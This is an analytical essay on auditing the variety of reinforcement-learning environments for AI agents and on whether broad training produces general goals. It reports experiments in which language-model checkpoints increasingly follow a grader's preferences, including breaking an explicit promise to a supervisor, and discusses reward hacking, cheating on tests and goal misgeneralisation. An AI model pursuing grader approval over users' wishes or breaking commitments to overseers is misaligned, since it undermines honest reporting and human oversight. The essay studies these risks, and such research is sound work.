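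Harder versions of an environment can separate agents that have mastered the original. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) made one benchmark's environments harder, which cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 86.67% to 28.57%. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 82.86% to 5.71%, so weaker agents might all be tied near zero. The harder version also differs from the environment the developer's agent trained on.

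Hints may help an auditor find unsolved environments that are difficult but possible. In *SPADE*, the same language model designs environments, writes a hint for each one, and trains on them. The reward for designing an environment depends partly on how much better the model does with the hint. In one example, the average score was 0 without the hint and 1 with it. No honest hint would help a model pass the contradictory tests.

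Learnability raises a timing problem. The table below gives invented success rates for the developer's model on five of the six environments. It omits the renumbered copy, which behaves like the original.

| Environment | Start | Middle | End | Highest p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount bug | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Contradictory tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
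| Rental site | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Simultaneous purchase | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spreadsheet | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |

At the end of training, the discount bug and the spreadsheet score the same as the contradictory tests, although the model improved on them by 70 and 60 percentage points. The simultaneous purchase scores highest, although the model improved less on it than on any other solvable task. Using each task's highest score across several checkpoints avoids this problem. But if the checkpoints are too far apart, a task whose success rate goes from 0 to 1 between them will look useless at both, so the auditor should also record the change in success rate. Even a large change doesn't prove that the environment taught the skill, because success on the renumbered copy would rise even if the agent had trained only on the original.

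Training systems already compute some of this information. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tracks the effective prompt ratio, the share of problems on which a model's attempts earn different rewards. Any developer that uses DAPO's filter has to compute this during training and could save it for each environment. *RLVE* also makes an environment's problems harder whenever the model gets at least 90% of the current hardest ones right. An auditor of such an environment needs to know which difficulty levels the model trained on, because a sample of only the easy problems would make it look as if the model had mastered the environment.

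### Does measured variety predict performance on new tasks?

The largest relevant study is *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, by Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026). They had a language model write 64 simulated apps, such as shops and music services, and generated 458,752 tasks in them. They trained 849 models on different selections of these tasks, then tested the models on unfamiliar tasks in four new apps of their own and in AppWorld, a separate benchmark with nine apps.

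With 64 to 512 training tasks, models did best when all the tasks came from just eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upwards, using all 64 apps was clearly best. Szot and colleagues summarised the results in a formula:

predicted score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A·S·D)) · σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

A is the number of apps, T is the number of task instructions per app, S is the number of starting databases per instruction, and D is the amount of data in each database, most of it irrelevant to the task. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. The first factor sets a ceiling on performance, and the second determines how close the model gets to it. The formula's average error was 0.0285, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the quarter of runs with the most computation, which the researchers had left out of the fit. A formula based only on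 the number of tasks had an error of 0.1706.

So the make-up of a collection helps to predict performance, at least for this generator. But the formula counts apps without measuring how different they are, so near-copies would count in full. It also multiplies A, S and D, so doubling the number of apps has the same predicted effect on the ceiling as doubling the amount of data in each database. The models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, and reinforcement learning might give different results.

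Szot and colleagues also compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. One had twice as many apps as the other, four times as many databases per instruction and twice as much data in each database, but far fewer instructions per app. Training on it raised the score on AppWorld's harder test from 38.4% to 45.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 73.8% to 74.1% for a 27-billion-parameter one. Because several settings differed between the sets, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra apps.

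In *DIVE*, Chen and colleagues compared variety with quantity more directly. They kept one training set at 12,000 examples but increased the number of subject areas its tools covered from one to four. They expanded another from 12,000 to 48,000 examples, all web research with the same search and browsing tools. Training on the 12,000 varied examples consistently gave better results than training on the 48,000 web research examples on benchmarks outside the training data. However, the four subject areas and the benchmarks both included finance and medicine, so some of the gain may have come from training on relevant subjects rather than from variety.

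*DIVE* also shows how counting different toolsets could mislead an auditor. Each task gets a random selection of 15 to 50 tools, so 48,000 examples contain 46,398 different toolsets. When Chen and colleagues kept the same finance tools and only added new combinations of them, performance improved a little and soon levelled off. When they also added new kinds of tools, performance improved faster and for longer, even though the number of different toolsets grew at a similar rate.

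Other results suggest that similarity is a poor guide to what an agent will learn. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta used reinforcement learning to train a model on one environment at a time, then tested it on others. Tasks in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, resemble the household chores in ALFWorld. Yet the model's success rate in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, but only to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *EnvScaler* also found that its gains did not depend mainly on the similarity between training and test environments.

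In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents' performance on other environments held up best when the training environments gave them a lot of information and required long plans. Adding irrelevant details to the training environments, without changing the tasks, improved overall performance on the other environments by 5.7% to 42.5%. They tested only four environments and call their evidence indicative.

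These irrelevant details matter for an audit because the language model would probably count the altered environments as copies. Szot and colleagues similarly found that, with more than 4,096 tasks, models did best when each instruction came with four different starting databases, which left fewer distinct instructions. So copies can be useful, though a renumbered discount bug is a smaller change than a new database.

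Adding more environments can also hurt performance. When Zhu and colleagues gave each environment 256 training examples, success on unseen visual puzzles peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. But in *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on tool-use benchmarks rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, though the gains slowed after 500. The Vendi score doesn't fully predict improvement either. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied it to different ways of solving the same questions. The best models tended to have trained on data with higher scores, but a higher score didn't always lead to better results.

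None of these studies measures variety with PATA-EC, ANNECS or cell coverage. Open-endedness research has had more influence on how developers select tasks. *SPADE* estimates regret from its hints and favours environments where the model succeeds 40% to 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept only reinforcement learning tasks that their model solved between one and five times in eight attempts, which is a minimal criterion, though they don't use the term. The ability profiles that Zhu and colleagues used to select environments are the closest to PATA-EC, since they are also based on what agents do. A set of environments chosen using a 4-billion-parameter model also worked better than a random set for training an 8-billion-parameter model from another family, InternVL3.

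### Access and cost

Each part of the audit needs something different from the developer.

| Part of the audit | What the auditor needs | What is possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The training logs | An unweighted sample, if the developer provides a full list |
| Rank distance | Environments that run, with their graders | Nothing, unless the developer runs the reference agents |
| Learnability | Checkpoints, or success rates saved during training | Estimates from public models of similar ability |
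| Interestingness | Task descriptions | Judgements about any examples the developer publishes |

Developers who don't want to hand over their environments could run the reference agents themselves and share only the table of success rates. Anyone could then recalculate the distances without learning what the tasks were. The auditor would need to check that the table was genuine, for instance by watching a random selection of the runs.

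With 200 environments, ten reference agents and 40 attempts each, the audit requires 80,000 attempts. Three checkpoints of the developer's model add another 24,000. Szot and colleagues used 1.8 million attempts to evaluate their models on two benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues collected 8,000 attempts to describe 200 environments. If an attempt costs $1, the audit costs about $104,000. That is a lot for an academic group but little for a major laboratory, since *SPADE* cites reports of laboratories considering environment budgets of more than $1 billion a year. The audit would cost far more if tasks took an agent several hours, or if it used the 400 attempts per agent needed to detect small differences.

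Published descriptions allow only a much weaker audit. If the developer lists the tools in each environment, the auditor can calculate the Jaccard distance between two environments, which is the fraction of their combined tools that only one of them has. An environment with "search", "click" and "buy" is at a distance of 0.5 from one with "search", "click" and "refund". *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) applies the same measure to the types of data in generated shops. The average distance between shops was 0.979 with its own method and 0.805 when a language model made changes without detailed guidance. But renaming every tool in one environment raises the distance to 1 without changing the work. Descriptions can show that a collection contains no medical tasks, for example, but not whether its thousand coding tasks all need the same fix.

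### Is the audit worth doing?

The main argument for the audit is that developers already use the number of environments as evidence of variety, and anyone can raise that number with copies. The lower count of groups is much harder to raise. The audit would also find environments that could teach the agent nothing, such as those with contradictory tests. PATA-EC doesn't require people to agree on a list of skills, and the auditor can test its groups on known copies or with a few training runs. If several developers took part, researchers would also have the data to find out which measures of variety predict anything.

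The main argument against such an audit is that nobody yet knows whether a higher count leads to better performance on new tasks. In the studies above, adding environments sometimes reduced performance, and some changes that an audit would count as copies improved it. A developer that removed such copies to get a better Vendi score could end up with a worse agent. Auditors would also have to replace the reference agents as more environments become too easy for them, which would make old and new results hard to compare. People may also read "400 distinct groups" as a guarantee of general ability, even if all 400 involve office software.

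The audit seems good enough to test a specific claim, such as whether 10,000 environments are mostly copies of a few hundred, but there isn't enough evidence to use it to certify that a curriculum is broad. To get that evidence, researchers could build several curricula of the same size and difficulty but with different numbers of groups, train the same model on each, and test the results on environments that the curricula's developers had never seen. Zhu and colleagues came close to this with their sets of 30 environments, but they also chose their best set to avoid conflicts between environments.

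## General goals: what broad training would and would not imply

A breadth score might also matter for safety. An agent trained on one kind of task may learn only habits that suit that task, while an agent trained on thousands of different tasks may learn an aim that it pursues in all of them and in situations its developers never tested. If this happens often, a high breadth score is a reason to examine the agent's aims more closely.

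### Ability, instructions and aims

An agent has general ability if it succeeds at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. It follows given goals if it pursues whatever goal its current instructions set. It has a general goal of its own if it pursues the same aim across many different environments, regardless of its instructions.

An agent shows ability if it can fix the discount bug and find the cheapest listing on the rental site. If somebody asks for the most expensive listing instead and the agent finds it, the agent is following the goal in the request. But if the agent looks for clues in both tasks about how the grader works and submits whatever it expects to score well, even when the user wanted something else, it has a general goal of getting high scores.

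A program that tries to collect coins in every video game but usually loses has a general goal without much general ability. On ordinary tasks, though, the three properties often produce the same behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the instruction changes, is missing, or conflicts with the suspected goal.

A goal in this sense is a pattern in behaviour, and it doesn't require a written plan inside the agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show how to measure one. They trained 108 small agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Some agents trained with a single goal object, and the rest trained with one and then another. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They call an agent's preferences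 coherent if every object can have one score such that

P(the agent picks A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should pick A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice about 90% of the time.

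The training didn't require this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between most of these objects. Each had also trained on only one or two goals. So an agent doesn't need broad training to pursue a coherent aim in unfamiliar environments. The aims were narrow, since they depended on an object's shape and, to a lesser extent, its colour.

### The argument in four steps

The argument that broad training leads to general goals goes like this:

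1. Breadth measures detect real variety in the training environments.
2. Varied training favours strategies that work in many environments over tricks that work in one.
3. General goals are among the strategies that work in many environments.
4. So an agent whose training scores high on breadth is more likely to have a general goal.

### Variety of terrain and variety of aims

The measures detect some real variety, as long as the auditor chooses suitable reference agents. But environments can differ in what makes success difficult while sharing the same criterion for success, and only differences in that criterion give the agent evidence about which goal is right.

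POET is an extreme case because all its courses, however varied, reward the robot for moving forward and put the finish line ahead of it. An agent that aims to move forward and one that aims for the finish line would therefore score the same on every course, so we can't tell from a breadth score for the run which of the two POET produced.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple environment where this difference matters. A mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. A mouse that goes to the cheese and a mouse that goes to the corner do equally well when the cheese is in that corner. A developer could generate a million different wall layouts and still not be able to distinguish the two mice if the cheese always stayed there.

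Whether PATA-EC detects that the cheese has moved depends on which goals the reference agents pursue. Suppose five agents rank A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, when the cheese is in the corner. A, B and C head for the corner, while D and E head for the cheese. When the cheese moves, A, B and C all fail, D comes first and E comes second. The distance between the two mazes is then 1.41, close to the maximum of 1.58. But if all five agents head for the corner, they all fail when the cheese moves. The distance is then 0.79, the same as for a maze that nobody can solve, so an auditor might set the maze aside as broken.

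An auditor could deal with this by choosing reference agents with different aims. For language models, the group could include one agent deliberately trained to exploit graders and another trained not to. If the exploiter suddenly ranks first in an environment, the grader probably accepts something other than what the task requires. This only works for aims the auditor has thought of, so it brings back some of the hand-picking that PATA-EC avoided.

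### Why a strategy that works everywhere might win

The second premise has some mathematics behind it. Biologists use the Price equation to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and several researchers now apply it to reinforcement learning. Let z be how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and let w be how much training reinforces that attempt, scaled so that the average is 1. Then

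change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E[w · Δz]

The first term describes selection, in which a trait spreads if attempts that show it tend to earn more reward. The second term covers changes in the trait from one version of the agent to the next. The selection term depends only on a correlation, so a trait that accompanies success can spread even if it does nothing to cause that success.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers tested this by tracking features inside a language model while training it on school mathematics with GRPO. Whether a feature became stronger or weaker was associated with its correlation with reward at the start of training. The size and course of the change differed between features.

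The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for behaviours. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and those attempts have an average advantage of Ā, each batch of GRPO training raises its log-weight by

κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose attempts with the behaviour earn g standard deviations more than attempts without it. Then it follows from the formula that the log-odds of the behaviour rise by 2κη · g · π(1 − π) per batch. This is the same curve as outcome variance. A behaviour in 1% of attempts grows about 25 times more slowly than one in half of them, and a behaviour that never appears can't grow at all. Beam's developers found that the starting frequency and the reward advantage together predicted the effects of reinforcement learning better than the starting frequency alone.

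Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they are spread evenly over 10 environments, the agent gets 1,000 attempts to discover and perfect a trick that works in only one of them. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10. In both cases, the agent can use all 10,000 attempts to practice a strategy that works in every environment and carries over fully between them. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, introduce a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. They say such measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative.

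The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The model divides attempts into those where the agent reasons about how to get reward and those where it relies on skills specific to the environment. Each approach improves with use, and learning carries over between similar environments. With one environment, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it works better from the start or improves much faster. With many environments, the learning that carries over accumulates, so reasoning about reward can become dominant from a much lower starting probability. The number of environments needed grows roughly as a power of how rare the reasoning was at first. So a developer couldn't rule out reward-seeking just because the starting model almost never reasons about reward.

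This result holds only if reward-seeking performs better on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at the task doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, which the essay's author calls unrealistic. A reader objects that the model ignores the extra work of reasoning about the grader. If an agent needs the specific skill anyway to score well, training might simply improve that skill.

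This premise is also in some tension with the first. In the essay's model, a general strategy gains from variety because practice in one environment improves it in others, and the simulations assume that this carry-over is weaker between less similar environments. Breadth scores, however, rise as environments become less similar, so a collection of completely unrelated environments would score highest, even though each might train its own separate strategy. If so, general strategies would benefit most from environments that differ enough to make local tricks useless but share enough for learning to carry over. None of the breadth measures detects that combination.

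### Skills, instructions or goals?

Even if varied training favours general strategies, many of those strategies are not goals. Reading the instructions carefully and running the tests before submitting help with almost any task. Arithmetic is another example, which a commenter on *Physics of RL* mentions as something that generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. The third premise therefore needs evidence that training on many tasks produces general goals, and the systems in open-endedness research provide surprisingly little.

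OMNI trains one agent on many tasks and tells it which task to do. An agent that always collected wood, regardless of the request, would fail when asked to make a stone pickaxe, so the training favours following the request. Following requests is a useful general behaviour, but the agent's aim changes with each task.

OMNI-EPIC varies the rewards much more, but it trains a separate agent for each task. Each agent starts as a copy of one that learned a similar task, so its training history is a short chain of related tasks. The archive can therefore be very broad even though each agent's training is narrow. An auditor studying an agent's goals would have to measure that agent's chain.

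AdA's training comes closest to the kind the argument describes. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained one agent, AdA, in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Tasks differ in their layout, objects and goals, and in rules such as "when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears". The agent often can't see part of a rule and has to discover it by experimenting. It gets several tries of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. Its network weights are fixed after training, but it remembers earlier tries.

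Most random tasks are too hard or too easy, so the team selected tasks automatically. One method compares AdA's score with that of a policy that does nothing, and keeps the task only if the scores meet certain conditions. The other keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. Both methods improved AdA considerably. AdA adapted about as fast as trained human players on hand-written tasks it had never seen.

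This is strong evidence that broad training can produce general ability, at least within one simulated world, but it is much harder to draw conclusions about goals. AdA receives a code for the current goal and earns reward only when that goal is met. It also receives its previous reward as an input. So at least two aims, meeting the coded goal and increasing the reward input, would do equally well on every training task. The variety of goals rules out a fixed aim such as "hold yellow spheres", which would fail on most tasks, but it doesn't rule out either of the other two.

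Researchers could test whether AdA's behaviour depends more on the instruction or on the reward by giving it the code for one goal while rewarding a different one. If, over several tries, it moved towards whatever earned reward, its behaviour would depend more on the reward. They could also leave the goal blank and see whether it still pursued anything consistently.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that training constrains an agent's actions more than its motives. A million successful attempts may determine how an agent behaves on tasks like those it trained on, and still be compatible with several reasons for behaving that way.

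### Reward-seeking in a language model

The best evidence for the third premise comes from a language model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They point out that tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, and they expect models to rely on it more with more training. This argument is close to the second and third premises combined.

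When a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders prefer. Both copies then received a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

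They did this with two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend, on average, across 14 coding tests in which the documents described harmless preferences, such as for double quotation marks or a certain kind of loop. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Its choices changed much less when the documents described conflicts between other parties.

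So one aim, pleasing the grader, influenced behaviour in tasks as different as formatting code and keeping a promise, which fits the definition of a general goal fairly well. Højmark and colleagues more cautiously treat reward-seeking as something a model shows on a particular range of inputs. A model might think about graders when it writes code and ignore them in ordinary conversation. Their test also can't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals.

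However, the experiment compares an early checkpoint with a late one, so it shows the effect of more training in that run but not whether broad training has a different effect from narrow training. Faulty graders might also matter more than variety. Højmark and colleagues found an average shift towards the grader's preferences of 86 percentage points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. A narrow curriculum with many exploitable graders could well produce more reward-seeking than a broad one with reliable graders.

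Pleasing the grader is only one general goal that broad training might produce. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also support a family of related motives, each of which training keeps or strengthens when the model acts on it. If that is right, a test that looks only for sensitivity to graders could miss some general goals, so a low result wouldn't be very reassuring.

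The conclusion of the four-step argument is therefore plausible but weakly supported. Theory gives reasons to expect varied training to favour general strategies, and some evidence shows that at least one general aim can grow during training. But no evidence links that growth to any measured breadth. Researchers could look for this link in the experiment that would test the audit, which trains copies of one model on curricula of different breadth. They would need to hold the share of faulty graders constant and apply Højmark and colleagues' test to each trained copy. Until then, a high breadth score should only slightly change our estimate of how likely general goals are.

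### How variety can remove a wrong goal

Variety might also make some unintended goals less likely. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the best-known demonstration, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It had learned a goal that matched the reward only because of where the training levels happened to place the coin.

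Training variety can lead an agent to the intended goal if it breaks the accidental pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recount that Langosco's team prevented the problem by moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when ordinary training can fail. Let α be the share of training mazes where the true goal and the accidental one call for different behaviour, and suppose the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the accidental goal loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Training never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within ε of the best possible average, with α ≤ ε, it may stop at an agent with the wrong goal. For example, if the cheese is out of the corner in 1% of mazes, the corner-seeking mouse's average reward is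 at most 0.01 below the best possible.

After deployment, the same mouse may encounter mazes where the cheese is almost never in the corner, and it will fail in most of them.

A curriculum that minimises the largest regret avoids this in theory. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high in exactly the mazes where the cheese has moved, so the program that picks mazes will pick those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result on this objective is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available mazes. The proof for this version assumes that the agent can see the whole maze.

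The experiments mostly agree with the theory. They used three environments: the maze with cheese in the corner, one where the cheese usually sits on a dish, and one where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mazes in the key environment usually have few keys and many chests, so a mouse can learn to value keys too highly. With randomly chosen mazes, agents learned the wrong goal until the informative mazes made up about 10% of training in the corner and key environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, every regret-based method tested was already reliable at 1%.

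The best results came from ACCEL, which edits mazes as well as replaying them, when the researchers gave it the exact highest possible return for each maze. It then learned the right goal in all three environments, even when only one maze in 100,000 was informative. When ACCEL instead used an estimate based on the highest return seen so far, it did worse than choosing mazes at random in the environment with keys and chests. High returns are rare when there are few chests, so the estimate was too low in the mazes that mattered most. ACCEL could succeed even when none of the original mazes were informative, but only if its edits could create informative ones, such as by moving the cheese.

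Variety works here because designers can move the cheese and keep rewarding the agent for reaching it, so an agent that aims for the corner loses reward. They cannot penalize reward-seeking this way, because the reward in every training environment is whatever the grader awards, and an agent that correctly predicts the grader will never lose reward by doing so. Højmark and colleagues make this argument and conclude that a wider range of training environments may not be enough to remove reward-seeking. Broad training can rule out aims tied to corners, coins or command names. The aims that survive include the intended one and the pursuit of reward, and more variety of the same kind would not favor one over the other.

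Faulty graders can make training favour an agent that does whatever scores best over an honest one. Suppose an agent can fool the grader on 2% of a curriculum's tasks, and honest attempts at those tasks earn nothing. The honest agent then loses up to 2% of the maximum reward on average. This reverses the cheese problem, because the rare informative tasks now favour the wrong goal. A curriculum based on regret would select those tasks, since a successful cheat shows that a higher return is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the informative mazes, and note that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. A developer who can't ensure a reliable reward there may strengthen the wrong goal by selecting tasks for high regret.

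### Auditing the training and choosing the tasks

An audit done after training can't change what an agent has learned or what it aims for, even if the audit finds 400 distinct groups of environments. The audit could affect later agents, though, if developers start adding environments to raise their audit scores.

Using the same measures to select tasks changes the agent directly, and different measures would push its goals in different directions. Suppose a mouse that has learned to go to the corner is placed in three kinds of maze. In the second kind, the cheese is close to the mouse's usual route, so the mouse finds it by chance half the time. The mouse has behaved this way for a while, so its learning progress is zero in all three.

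| Position of the cheese | Success rate p | p(1 − p) | True regret | Regret estimated from the mouse's own best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the usual route | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Far from the route | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

True regret ranks the most informative maze highest. Outcome variance and estimated regret both score that maze zero because the mouse never succeeds there, and POET's minimal criterion and DAPO's filter would do the same. These measures do not distinguish an agent that has the wrong goal from one that lacks the ability.

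These measures may still help indirectly. Mazes with the cheese near the route would score well, and a mouse that practised on them might start to look for the cheese itself. It would then sometimes succeed in the harder mazes too. This depends on the generator producing these intermediate mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied how curricula based on diversity or learnability affect goal misgeneralisation.

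The effect of a novelty score is harder to predict. If its distance measure includes the cheese's position, it could favour mazes where the cheese has moved. If not, the search could use its whole budget on new wall layouts. OMNI's language model might do better, since a person who read that the cheese had moved would probably see why that matters. But if the model were given only the fact that the mouse had mastered thousands of cheese mazes, it might classify another one as boring.

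The order of training also matters. When Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then another, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new features. Reversing the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. The proposed audit deliberately ignores order, which makes sense for measuring variety, but two curricula with identical breadth scores could therefore leave agents with different goals.

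Agents in these experiments also tended to pursue more kinds of object when their training goals had involved a wider range of features. The four-step argument predicts that variety will produce a single overarching aim, but there is no sign that it did so here. These agents were small networks in mazes, trained on at most two goals, so it would be unwise to expect the same from a language model trained on thousands.

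### Warnings from within the field

Open-endedness researchers have written about safety, though more about the generating process than about the goals of the agents it trains. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. People want an open-ended system because it produces things they didn't think of, which also means they can't list in advance what it might produce. A developer can restrict the generator to safe kinds of environment, but each restriction may cut off stepping stones to something useful.

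Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI, and they also expect it to become a critical area for safety. They ask how people will understand and guide systems that keep creating new things. This could become difficult because, under their definition, a system can stay open-ended for a powerful observer after it has stopped being learnable for people. If people can no longer predict what a system will do next, they are less likely to notice that its aims have changed.

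In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, Sheth and colleagues argue that systems which keep changing and building on their own output are harder to align, predict and control, and that researchers have paid too little attention to these risks. If an agent's curriculum never ends, passing a safety test once is weak evidence of how it will behave later. The generator may produce a new kind of environment after the test, and training on it could strengthen an existing goal or add a new one. Developers would need to repeat tests like Højmark and colleagues' throughout training, especially after the generator starts producing a new kind of environment.
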